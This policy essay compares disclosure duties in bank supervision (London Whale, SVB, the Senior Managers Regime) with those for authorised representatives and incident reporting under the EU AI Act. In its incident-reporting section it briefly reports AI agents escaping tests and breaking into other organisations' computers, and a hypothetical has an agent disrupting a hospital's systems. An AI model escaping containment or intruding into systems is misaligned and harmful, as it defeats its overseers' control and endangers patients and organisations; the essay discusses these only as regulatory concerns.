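After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had avoided blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016. Regulators must approve each person who takes a senior post at a bank, and the bank must write down what that person is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, regulators can fine or ban the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The head of compliance and the money laundering reporting officer both need this approval.

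The regime also requires each senior manager to personally disclose any information that the regulators would reasonably expect to receive, much as Principle 11 requires of the firm. A compliance chief who knows that colleagues are hiding a serious problem therefore can't safely leave it to them to tell the regulators.

The personal duty matters because a bank's answer to its regulator can depend on the person with the most to hide, as happened at Barclays when Jes Staley was chief executive. In 2019 the FCA asked Barclays about Staley's relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Barclays replied promptly and through the proper channel, in a letter that Staley had approved, that the two had not been close. Emails from JPMorgan, Staley's previous employer, suggested otherwise. The FCA decided to ban Staley from senior posts in finance, and in June 2025 a tribunal upheld the ban and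 set his fine at about £1.1 million.

It is less clear whether the regime has changed behaviour more generally. In a PRA evaluation published in 2020, nearly all the firms surveyed said it had improved individual conduct. This is weak evidence because the firms were answering their own regulator, as in the survey of data protection officers. Penalties against senior managers have been rare, which could mean that the threat works or that cases are hard to prove. All banks joined the regime on the same day, so there is no similar group to compare them with. The regime has at least made it easier to find out who was responsible for what. A better test of its effect on disclosure would be whether banks now report serious problems sooner after discovering them, but the PRA's survey did not measure that.

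The industry thinks the regime broadly works but involves too much administration, according to Reed Smith's *FCA and PRA confirm changes to SMCR to streamline senior manager accountability* (2026). The government and both regulators want to halve the burden while keeping individuals accountable, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026). The first reforms, in the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026), mostly took effect on 24 April 2026 and include changes to criminal record checks, references and the rule that lets someone fill a senior post for 12 weeks without approval.

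Further cuts need legislation, which the government announced in May 2026. Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6* (2026) expects the legislation to remove the *Certification Regime* from statute. Under that regime, banks must check every year that less senior staff whose mistakes could do serious harm are fit for their jobs. The government also wants regulators to decide on senior appointments within two months instead of three. They already do so in most cases, including 94.7 percent at the FCA, by its own figure. None of these changes removes a senior manager's duty to disclose, so the reform should have little effect on whether regulators hear bad news.

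### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, lost at least $6.2 billion on trades that its resident supervisors barely knew about. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed the case from internal documents and interviews and published its report in March 2013.

The trades belonged to the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out. Its London traders held a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies will fail to repay their debts. According to The Hill's *Senate report rips JPMorgan for skirting rules, disguising losses*, the office told the OCC in January 2012 that it planned to shrink the portfolio, but then tripled it over the next quarter. By the end of March its net face value was $157 billion. The positions were so large that traders at other firms called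 Bruno Iksil, who ran the trades, the London Whale.

The OCC stopped receiving two kinds of data. One was a daily profit and loss report on JPMorgan's investment bank, a separate unit, which stopped arriving in late January or early February, according to Treasury & Risk's *JP Morgan Misled Regulator, Investors* (2013). The Los Angeles Times (2013) reported that Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, had ordered the halt because he thought the reports were "too much information". When the bank's finance chief later agreed to the OCC's request to resume them, Dimon reportedly raised his voice in anger.

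That report would not have revealed the London losses, because it covered a different unit. The more important gap arose when the Chief Investment Office began leaving the portfolio's performance out of its regular reports to the OCC. The OCC did not notice that reports were missing until journalists wrote about the trades.

The bank's own limits had been giving warnings since January. The Chief Investment Office breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of the year. They included limits on:

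- *value-at-risk*, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day
- the portfolio's sensitivity to small changes in the cost of insuring corporate debt, which it exceeded by more than 1,000 percent in April
- losses in a simulated market crisis
- actual losses over a set period

When the value-at-risk limit became a problem in January, the bank introduced a new model that cut the office's figure by about half overnight, though the portfolio was no safer. The OCC received notice of the limit breaches and the new model but did not press the bank about them.

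Press reports on 6 April finally prompted questions. Those who answered included executives of the Chief Investment Office itself, such as its head, Ina Drew. According to American Banker's *Serious Shortfalls at JPM, OCC over London Whale*, the OCC received limited data and "blanket reassurances". On 13 April JPMorgan's finance chief told investors that the positions were "fully transparent to the regulators". By the end of the month the OCC considered the matter closed. On 10 May the bank announced a $2 billion loss, which kept growing.

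Some people in London knew much more. Iksil complained that a superior's proposed values for the portfolio, $400 million above market prices, were "getting idiotic". An examiner who had spoken freely to Iksil in March might have learned more than the OCC did from its official contacts in April. JPMorgan said its senior managers had acted in good faith and never intended to mislead anyone.

The bank acted as a buffer here, but the OCC made that easy. An examiner with a list of expected reports could have noticed in February that some were missing. Examiners with access to a building in New York also learn little about a trading desk in London unless they ask about it.

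British regulators enforced the duty to disclose only afterwards. In September 2013 the FCA fined JPMorgan £137.6 million for its handling of the trades, partly because the bank had broken Principle 11, which contains the duty. In 2016 it fined Achilles Macris, who had overseen the London office, £792,900 for not being open with the regulator about the portfolio's problems. The duty did not get the problems disclosed in time, but it let the FCA punish the bank and a senior executive for failing to disclose them as well as for bad trading.

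### What David Beim found at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York oversees many of the largest American banking groups. After the 2008 crisis, William Dudley, the New York Fed's president, asked Columbia finance professor David Beim to find out why it had missed the danger. Dudley gave Beim unlimited access, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014).

Beim's 2009 report describes supervisors who were afraid to speak up. Staff sought consensus before raising a concern, and each round of discussion could weaken it. Some deferred too much to the banks and accepted their assurances. One person told Beim that examiners on a new posting showed signs of capture within three weeks.

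*Regulatory capture* means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates more than the public. It can happen without bribery, because an examiner who works in a bank every day depends on its staff for information and may hope to work there later. The examiner may also come to see the bank's problems as its managers do. Beim relied on interviews, which can't show how often capture changed a decision. But the staff he interviewed had little reason to criticise their own employer, which makes their accounts more credible.

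### Carmen Segarra's recordings

The New York Fed hired more specialist examiners after the crisis, partly to deal with such problems. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined in October 2011 and helped supervise Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed and pressed her to soften the finding. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012.

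Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. The news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts in September 2014. In one, supervisors discuss a Goldman deal with the Spanish bank Santander that a senior supervisor considered legal but "shady". They question Goldman about it politely, and afterwards one examiner worries that criticism might discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals in future.

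That worry deserves more sympathy than it got, because a supervisor who punishes every disclosure may receive fewer of them. But a supervisor whose main aim is to keep receiving information ends up with plenty of it and no willingness to use it. Principle 11 deals with this better, because under it a bank that hides a problem breaks a rule even if the problem itself was legal.

The New York Fed "categorically" rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision. It said it had fired Segarra for poor performance, not for raising concerns. Goldman said it did have a conflicts policy. A federal judge dismissed Segarra's lawsuit in 2014, holding that the law she relied on did not cover her complaint, and her appeal failed. The courts therefore never decided whether the New York Fed had fired her because of her findings. The published extracts are a small, selected part of the recordings.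 They are good evidence of how some supervisors talked when they thought nobody outside could hear, but they don't show how typical those conversations were.

### Silicon Valley Bank

The supervisors had written down many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems before it failed in March 2023. The bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and the funds that invested in them. It had put much of their money into long-term securities, which lost value as interest rates rose. Ninety-four percent of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

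On 8 March SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss on sales of securities. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected further withdrawals of more than $100 billion, according to Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026). Regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

The Federal Reserve (2023) published its own review seven weeks later, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. Barr blamed SVB's managers first, but also found that supervisors had not fully understood the bank's weaknesses and had done too little about the ones they identified. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*.

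Examiners were slow to turn their findings into pressure on SVB. They noticed weaknesses in how the bank handled interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but did not issue a formal finding on it until November 2022. They planned to lower the relevant rating, but the bank failed first. They also spent more than seven months preparing an informal agreement that would have required SVB to fix other problems, but never delivered it. SVB's managers had responded to worrying results from an interest rate model by changing its assumptions, and JPMorgan had done something similar with its value-at-risk model.

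The two official reviews differ on what caused the delay. Barr blamed looser rules for medium-sized banks, introduced in 2019 after Congress changed the law, and less assertive supervision under earlier leaders. Staff had described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before drawing a conclusion. According to a critical letter to the Fed on the Senate Banking Committee website, the Fed's inspector general also pointed to the looser rules.

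Michelle Bowman, the current vice chair for supervision, commissioned another review from a consultancy, Starling. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the earlier review as rushed and limited in scope. In September 2026 Bowman announced Starling's first findings, including that supervisors knew, or should have known, about SVB's weaknesses by March 2022. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports that examiners held back because they thought doing nothing was personally safer than acting and being wrong. Starling did not blame the looser rules.

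Starling's second set of findings, which Bowman described to Congress at the end of November, showed that supervisors had in fact taken substantial action, but that it had not solved the problems. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) reports that Starling blamed a division of authority between the Federal Reserve Board in Washington and the regional banks.

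Observers doubted that the new review would be apolitical even before it reported its findings (Campbell, 2026, *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*). Senator Elizabeth Warren called the review an attempt to rewrite history to justify deregulation. The Fed had not released the full report when Bowman announced the first findings, so outsiders could not check the evidence behind them. Barr's review was also the Fed's account of its own failure, though the Fed published it along with many supporting documents.

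The explanations are compatible. An examiner who is afraid of being wrong will hesitate even more if the agency's leaders seem to want fewer findings. Both reviews agree that information reached the Fed well before the bank failed. A stronger duty on SVB to report problems would probably have added to the information that supervisors were already slow to act on.

### What makes resident supervision work

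Supervision seems to reduce risk when supervisors give a bank enough attention. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares the largest banks in each Fed district, which the Fed watches more closely, with banks of similar size that rank lower in their own districts. The closely watched banks had less risky loans and steadier earnings, and grew no more slowly. The researchers worked for the New York Fed, but their method is good. It measures the effect of supervisory attention in general, not of having supervisors on site.

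Four arrangements help to turn access into action.

**Independent funding.** The Fed pays for itself mainly from its own investments, and the OCC from fees on banks. A hostile legislature therefore can't easily cut their budgets to help a bank. But fees create a different weakness if banks can choose their regulator. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched from the OCC to another federal agency that was widely seen as more lenient. Congress later abolished that agency.

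**Legal access.** OCC examiners may look into all of a bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. A bank can also share confidential legal advice it has received with US supervisors without losing the right to keep it from others, which removes one of the better reasons for a liaison to withhold a document.

**Graded sanctions.** Supervisors can issue a private finding, lower a bank's rating, restrict its business, impose a public order or remove its managers. They can therefore respond mildly to a small problem and escalate if the bank ignores it. At SVB, supervisors mostly kept issuing more private findings, the mildest of these sanctions.

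**Staff rotation.** The OCC normally moves the examiner in charge of a large bank after about five years, before the relationship becomes too comfortable. US law also bars senior examiners from taking a job at a bank they supervised until a year after leaving the agency. After each rotation, though, the new examiner has to learn how a complicated bank works, and will depend on its liaison team while doing so.

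Research on American state-chartered banks gives some idea of how much an examiner's institution matters. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many of these banks on a fixed schedule. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) found that federal examiners were about twice as likely as state examiners to lower a bank's rating. They attributed the gap partly to state regulators' concern for the local economy and to differences in resources, and found little sign that examiners were lenient to win jobs at banks.

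### How US supervision changed in 2025 and 2026

The Fed has since changed both what its examiners look for and who directs them. In an October 2025 memo, the Fed told examiners to focus on material financial risks and not to give too much attention to "processes, procedures, and documentation" (Fortune, 2025). Its *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* warned staff not to assume that past practices would continue. The Fed replaced the statement with an updated version in April 2026 (Sullivan & Cromwell, *Federal Reserve Publishes Updates to Memo*, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine judged in *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) that the changes on balance favour the banks.

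Bowman has also cut the Fed's supervision division by about 30 percent. Every member of a large-bank examination team must now be a commissioned examiner or be working towards becoming one through a four-year training programme, according to National Mortgage News' *Bowman's reform agenda targets ratings, supervision, capital*. In October 2026 the Fed announced that it would reorganise supervision into five regions, each under one leader (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). Examination teams must also send the division's leaders a monthly report on any matter on which they were unsure whether to act.

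The monthly reports are a sensible response to what happened at SVB. They let examiners raise a concern without first proving it, and make it harder for a committee to suppress one. Clearer regional leadership should help for the same reason. But a smaller staff will have less time to look for problems.

The new focus on financial risk is harder to judge. Bowman argued in a speech published by the Federal Reserve that "more findings do not equal better supervision", and SVB's 31 open findings support the point. SVB's interest rate risk was the sort of danger the memo tells examiners to pursue. At JPMorgan, however, the early signs were matters of process: missing reports, repeated limit breaches and a convenient change of model. An examiner who had learned to treat these as paperwork might have overlooked them until the losses were too large to hide.

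### The four questions for both roles

Compliance officers usually learn of a risk if the bank's monitoring detects it or an employee tells them. Resident supervisors can also learn of it and compare what different departments tell them. But they see mainly what the bank already measures, and they can miss a unit in another country.

In Britain, Principle 11 requires banks to tell their regulators, without being asked, anything the regulators would reasonably expect to know. A compliance chief who is an approved senior manager has the same duty. American banks have many specific reporting duties but no general one as broad as Principle 11, so their supervisors depend more on asking. The Fed's own examiners now have a similar duty to report their doubts to its leaders through monthly reports.

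Compliance officers who speak up can lose their careers at the bank, though in Britain they can also be fined or banned for staying silent. Supervisors face a weaker version of the same choice. An examiner who raises a false alarm annoys the bank and perhaps a superior, while one who says nothing shares the blame with a committee if the bank later fails. Segarra's dismissal, whatever the reason, is unlikely to have encouraged other examiners to challenge banks.

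A bank supervisor can understand a compliance officer's report and has wide powers to act on it, more so than most authorities that receive reports from other industries. An examiner's concerns go to superiors with the same expertise and powers, but those superiors may want more evidence than there is time to collect when a danger is moving fast.

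## Local representatives under AI law

The AI Office has no presence inside AI developers comparable to that of bank supervisors, who can read a bank's internal reports and question its staff. Many of the companies it supervises are also outside the EU. For those companies, the AI Act gives it a local contact, the *authorised representative*, who does much the same work as a representative under the GDPR. The main difference is that an authorised representative must resign and inform the AI Office if the developer seems to be breaking the Act. However, OpenAI and Google name Irish companies as the providers of their models, so according to them, they have no representative to whom this duty could apply.

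### What Article 54 requires

Article 54, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider established outside the EU to appoint a representative established in the EU, by written mandate, before placing a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. The provider doesn't have to send the mandate to the AI Office, but the representative must give the Office a copy if it asks for one.

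The provider must also enable the representative to do its job, which starts with two checks. The representative first checks that the technical documentation exists. Annex XI of the Act lists what it must contain, including the model's architecture and the data and amount of computing power used for training. For a model with systemic risk, the provider must add its evaluation results and describe any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

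The second check is much harder. The representative must verify that the provider has met all its duties under Article 53 and, for models with systemic risk, Article 55. Article 53 requires a copyright policy, a public summary of the training content, and information for companies that build products on the model. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents.

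Confirming that a developer has done enough to reduce systemic risk is harder than confirming that a document exists, because it requires judging the developer's tests and safeguards. Few law firms could do that. Article 54 does not specify how thorough the check must be or how often the representative must repeat it, so one representative might ask the client to sign a checklist, while another might commission an audit.

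The representative must keep a copy of the technical documentation available to the AI Office and national authorities for ten years after the model goes on the market. Officials can get the file even if the developer has gone bankrupt or stopped replying. The article does not specify who keeps the file if the representative resigns before the ten years are over.

The representative must also give the AI Office any information needed to show that the provider complies, but only after a *reasoned request*, in which the Office explains why it is asking. The representative must cooperate in any action the authorities take over the model, including when another company has built the model into a product such as a tutoring app.

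The mandate must let the authorities write to the representative "in addition to or instead of" the provider, the same wording as in the GDPR. A developer therefore can't insist that all correspondence go through its representative. The European Commission says the AI Office has held its technical dialogues directly with providers since August 2025. The office probably learns more from these than it would from letters to a representative.

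### The exemption for open-source models

A provider needs no representative if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. To qualify, it must also publish the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and information about the model's architecture and use. A company that published the weights but banned commercial use would probably not qualify.

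The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). A foreign company that gives away such a model must still appoint a representative. Friedl omits this limit when describing the exemption, so a developer relying on that description could wrongly conclude that it needs no representative.

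The limit makes sense because once people have downloaded an open model, they can strip out its safeguards, and the provider cannot recall the copies. The AI Office therefore needs to hear about a dangerous open model before its release, while there may still be time to stop it.

### The duty to resign and inform

Under Article 54(5), the representative must end the mandate if it "considers or has reason to consider" that the provider is acting contrary to its obligations. It must then immediately tell the AI Office that it has done so and why.

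The words "has reason to consider" resemble the "reasonable grounds" in the British offence for money laundering reporting officers. A representative that holds documents showing an obvious breach can't avoid the duty by declining to conclude that there was one, and the duty applies even without proof.

Suppose a developer in Toronto sells access in Europe to a model with systemic risk, and pays a firm in Vienna to represent it. An AI agent running on the model breaks into a hospital's computers and disrupts treatment. Article 55 requires the developer to report this to the AI Office as a serious incident, but its managers decide not to. If the Vienna firm finds out, it must resign and tell the AI Office why, so the office still learns of the incident. The GDPR would not require a representative in the same position to tell the regulator anything.

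Suppose nobody has been harmed, but the developer's testers discover that a safeguard blocks far fewer attacks than stated in the technical file, and they start repairing it. The AI Office would want to know, because this affects how dangerous the model is. But the developer may be meeting its duty to reduce risks by repairing the safeguard, in which case the Vienna firm has no breach to report. European medicines law covers such cases better, because a drug company must tell regulators about an emerging safety issue even if it has done nothing wrong.

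Reporting also ends the representative's relationship with the developer. A money laundering reporting officer who files a report keeps the job and can continue monitoring the account. The Vienna firm can send one message, then loses its fee and its access to the developer. The AI Office gains a good reason to investigate but loses its local contact when it has the most questions. The developer can appoint a replacement, and Article 54 does not require anyone to tell the new firm why the old one left.

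The duty applies to trivial breaches as well as grave ones. If the developer publishes its training summary two weeks late, a literal reading would require the Vienna firm to resign. Most firms would surely warn the client first and give it time to comply. This may be the rule's most useful effect, since a client is more likely to act on a warning when the firm can point out that it will otherwise have to inform the AI Office. But the Office would not hear about problems resolved this way, even if they had endangered people for months.

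The public might not hear about a resignation either, because Article 54 requires the representative to inform the AI Office but does not require anyone to publish the notice.

### A subsidiary and a paid firm

The Toronto developer could instead appoint its own subsidiary in Dublin. Staff there may share the parent's computer systems and know some of its engineers, so they could learn a lot about the model. They would still depend on people in Canada to tell them about a new problem, as Twitter's Irish subsidiary depended on its American parent for news of a data breach.

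The subsidiary would almost certainly not resign, because its parent appoints and can replace its directors. By ending the mandate, the directors would be accusing their owner of breaking the law and would leave it selling a model in the EU without the representative it needs. They would be more likely to press the parent privately to fix the problem. If the parent refused, the directors could probably find a lawyer to advise them that the law was unclear.

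The Vienna firm is more independent but knows less. It depends mainly on what the client sends, and a developer has good reasons not to send an outside firm its most sensitive test results, such as a working method for defeating a safeguard. The firm can reply that Article 54 requires the client to enable it to do its checks. If the client still refuses, it is in breach, which gives the firm grounds to resign. This argument should work well on a small client, but the firm would hesitate to use it on a developer whose fee pays several salaries.

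Representation is also a competitive business. EDPO, which sells this service, offered a 20 percent discount to clients who signed up before 2 August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models began. A firm competing on price can't easily afford a careful review of a developer's safety tests. It also has a reason to avoid one, because learning more about the developer makes it more likely to find grounds for resigning.

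A firm paid to act as a representative would probably resign if a client stopped answering letters, since it would lose little. It might also resign over a plain breach, such as having no technical documentation at all. It is much less likely to resign over the disputed technical questions on which the AI Office most needs outside information, such as whether a developer has done enough testing of its model's ability to help people make biological weapons.

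The AI Office has opened a secure whistleblower tool to people who work with providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. On an ordinary reading, that includes employees of the Vienna firm. An employee who disagrees with the partners could use the tool to report a suspected breach without the firm having to give up its client, but would take the risk alone.

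### Whom the developers have named

Article 54 does not require a provider to publish its representative's name. However, another part of the Act requires providers to publish a summary of the content they used to train a model, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) has a space for the representative's name and contact details.

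OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names OpenAI Ireland Ltd, in Dublin, as the provider and fills in the space for a representative with "Not applicable (provider established in the Union)". OpenAI had given the same answer five weeks earlier in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026). Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) names Google Ireland Limited as the provider of its Gemini 3 Pro models and leaves the space for a representative blank. Google did the same for its Gemma 4 models.

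Article 54 does not apply if the provider is an Irish company. Both developers are American, but the Act's definition of a provider, as worded in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 22*, includes a company that "has" a model developed and then places it on the market. An Irish subsidiary could therefore argue that it is the provider because it has its models developed by its parent in California. The AI Office might still ask how far the subsidiary controls what it sells.

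The EU probably loses little by having an Irish provider instead of an Irish representative. The representative's duty to resign and inform no longer applies, but a subsidiary was never likely to act on it. The EU gains a company within its borders that must meet all of a provider's duties itself, including reporting serious incidents, and that the Commission can fine directly.

How much the Irish company knows matters more. The Irish decision against Twitter held the subsidiary responsible for its parent's delay. The same reasoning would suit the AI Act well, because a provider could otherwise delay an incident report by keeping its Dublin office uninformed. But the decision was made under the GDPR and does not bind the AI Office.

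The size of a possible fine is also uncertain. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the percentage limit on fines depends on the provider's worldwide turnover, but the article does not specify whether a subsidiary's turnover includes its parent's. EU competition law generally counts the whole group's turnover, and the Commission would presumably want to do the same.

A developer's company in Dublin also gives officials somewhere to inspect. In July 2026 the EU adopted the part of the Digital Omnibus that amends the AI Act. According to the Council of the EU's text, the amendments put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. For these systems, its officials can enter the company's EU premises, copy records and ask staff to explain them. They can't inspect a laboratory in California, because this power applies only within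 the EU.

The representatives that other developers have named are harder to identify. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* describes collecting the summaries one at a time because no public register lists them. By about July 2026, Maynard had found summaries for eleven models from seven providers. Anthropic, xAI and the French developer Mistral had not published any. Some of the gaps exist because providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025. In August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported on 39 summaries and found that some companies had put theirs where few people would look.

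The AI Office can ask a provider who represents it, but a member of the public with evidence of a breach has to search company websites, much as GDPR complainants do.

### Who can be fined

Friedl advised in January 2025 that representatives can be fined under the AI Act. The Act counts them as "operators" and lists them in its article on penalties. The advice is right for some representatives, but probably wrong for those of general-purpose AI providers.

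The relevant passage, Article 99(4)(b), covers "obligations of authorised representatives pursuant to Article 22", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. Article 22 is about high-risk AI systems, such as software for choosing among job applicants. Foreign providers of those systems will also need a representative, who will have a similar duty to resign and inform. The July 2026 amendments postponed Article 22 until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for the rest.

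Article 54 governs representatives of general-purpose AI providers, but Article 99(4) does not mention it. The fines for general-purpose models are in Article 101, which covers only providers. Steptoe divides the fines the same way in its chart of the Act's penalties.

Article 99(1), as amended, requires member states to set penalties for "any infringement of this Regulation by operators". A national authority could also argue, then, that a representative that fails to resign has infringed the Act and can be fined. That argument looks weak, because Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the chapter that contains Article 54.

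The other argument relies on the AI Office's new power to fine companies for breaking any applicable rule in connection with AI systems built on their own models. That power covers the systems' providers and companies in the same group that use the systems, but not an outside firm in Vienna.

A representative can probably still be fined for lying, because Article 99(5) penalises misleading answers to national authorities and isn't limited to providers. But the Act seems to impose no fine on a representative that finds clear evidence of a hidden incident and does nothing, even though the representative has a duty to report.

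### Medical devices and online platforms

EU law on medical devices is much tougher on representatives. If a foreign manufacturer has not met its obligations, Article 11 of the Medical Device Regulation makes its representative liable for defective devices "jointly and severally" with the manufacturer. A patient injured by a faulty insulin pump can then claim full compensation from the representative, which must try to recover the money from the manufacturer abroad.

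The representative also has more duties. It must immediately pass on to the manufacturer any complaint from a patient or doctor about a suspected incident, and must always have an expert in device regulation available. It has the same duty to resign and inform as under the AI Act. If the manufacturer changes representatives, an agreement must settle how the old one hands over its documents. Article 54 of the AI Act does not require such an agreement.

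Joint liability, like the liability once proposed for GDPR representatives, encourages representatives to check a company carefully before signing and to keep quiet afterwards. It would also transfer badly to frontier AI. An insurer can estimate the cost of faulty insulin pumps, but not the damage from a model that helps someone attack a power grid. Few firms would accept that risk, and those that did might have no money to pay damages.

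Article 13 of the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and other internet services, requires a foreign service to give its representative enough power and resources to cooperate with the authorities. The service must also send the representative's name to a national regulator and make it public. Authorities can hold the representative liable when the service breaks the law, but the article does not require the representative to resign or to report a breach.

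A platform's representative is therefore easy to find and can be punished for its client's conduct, but has no duty to volunteer information. A representative under Article 54 of the AI Act does have that duty, but can be hard to find and faces no clear penalty. At least the rule that a representative's name must be public would be easy to copy into the AI Act.

### South Korea's domestic agent

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Foreign AI companies with no address in the country must appoint a *domestic agent* if their revenue or number of Korean users exceeds a set threshold. The EU's rule has no minimum company size.

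The company must report the appointment to the Ministry of Science and ICT, so officials know whom to contact from the start. The agent has three main tasks:

- submitting the results of the safety measures that the law requires for models trained with very large amounts of computing power
- applying to the ministry for confirmation of whether a system is "high-impact", the Korean counterpart of high-risk
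- supporting the company's measures to make high-impact systems safe

The first task is closer to reporting risk-relevant information than anything an EU representative routinely does. The company must submit its safety results, whereas the technical file stays in Vienna until someone requests it. But the agent submits what the company has written and has no duty to check it. An agent who thought the results were false would not have to resign or tell the ministry.

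If the agent breaks the law while doing these tasks, the law treats the company as having done so. This avoids the long European argument over who pays. However, a company that appoints no agent risks a fine of only up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which for a large developer would be less than the cost of the agent. The Korean government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

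### The first requests for information

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. More than 30 companies received requests, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*.

*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Andreas Mätzler, is the fullest account of these requests from a representative's side. Mätzler founded Prighter, which represents AI providers as well as companies under the GDPR. According to Mätzler, supervision before August had been "very cooperative", but the requests showed that the AI Office now expected providers to have worked out whether their models were general-purpose and posed systemic risk, written the documentation and appointed a representative.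 It also expected them to have signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

Mätzler has an obvious interest in telling AI companies that the regulator expects them to have a representative. The claim is still believable, because the law requires most foreign providers to have one and Prighter's work lets Mätzler see directly how the Office treats them. It is weaker evidence of what the regulator expects from OpenAI or Google, which have large legal teams and no representative.

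Each document was titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler considers misleading. In the July 2026 amendments, a simple request is one the AI Office makes about an AI system, and the company need not answer it, but any answer it gives must be correct. Article 101, which covers models, does not distinguish simple requests from others and lets the Commission fine a provider for failing to comply with a request, so a provider would be unwise to rely on the title.

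The AI Office chose the questions in these requests, and a representative's job was to get them to the right people and return the answers on time. This helps a small developer in Toronto with no staff in Brussels, particularly if its representative has already handled the same questions for other clients. It also helps the AI Office, whose small enforcement staff now has dozens of replies to read. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about particular safety incidents.

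## Incident reporting by AI developers, and what reached the regulator in 2026

An authorised representative mostly answers questions from the AI Office. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the Office without being asked, a duty that was first seriously tested in 2026. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI reported its most serious incident to the AI Office. Outside researchers revealed another incident four months after it happened.

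### The duty under the AI Act

Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission makes clear that a company does not admit wrongdoing by sending a report. Without that assurance, a cautious lawyer might advise a company not to report until it knew whether it was at fault.

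The Act defines a serious incident by its results. An AI system must directly or indirectly cause one of the following:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that companies trying to build reporting procedures have complained about this.

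The Code of Practice replaces "undue delay" with fixed deadlines for the first report. OpenAI agreed to these deadlines by signing the whole Code.

| Type of harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

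A company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and must send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The Code's list includes cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition does not mention. If an agent breaks into a company's servers and leaves without damaging anything, the incident therefore fits the Code's list much better than the Act's definition.

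The deadlines start when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, but the Code does not specify whose awareness counts. For drug companies, the awareness of any employee or contractor counts. An AI developer could argue that it was not "aware" until its managers were, which would give it more time to report if the managers were told late.

### Who inside the company must report

The duty belongs to the provider, and no named person shares it. Commitment 8 of the Code comes closest to creating such a role. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of how to interpret this commitment, lists four responsibilities that a provider must assign:

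- *risk oversight*, which could go to a committee of the board
- *risk ownership*, for the managers whose work creates the risk, such as a head of research
- *risk support and monitoring*, for someone like a chief risk officer
- *risk assurance*, for internal or external auditors who check the others' work

The provider must describe this arrangement in its safety framework. It must also give the people concerned enough staff, money, computing power and access to information, and promote what the Code calls a healthy risk culture.

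This structure is sensible and resembles the one in a large bank, but it divides up the work of managing risk, and none of the four roles includes a duty to contact the AI Office. A British money laundering reporting officer who gives in to a manager's pressure not to report may be committing a crime, whereas a chief risk officer at an AI developer who does the same breaks no rule in the Act or the Code, and any fine goes to the company.

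### California and New York

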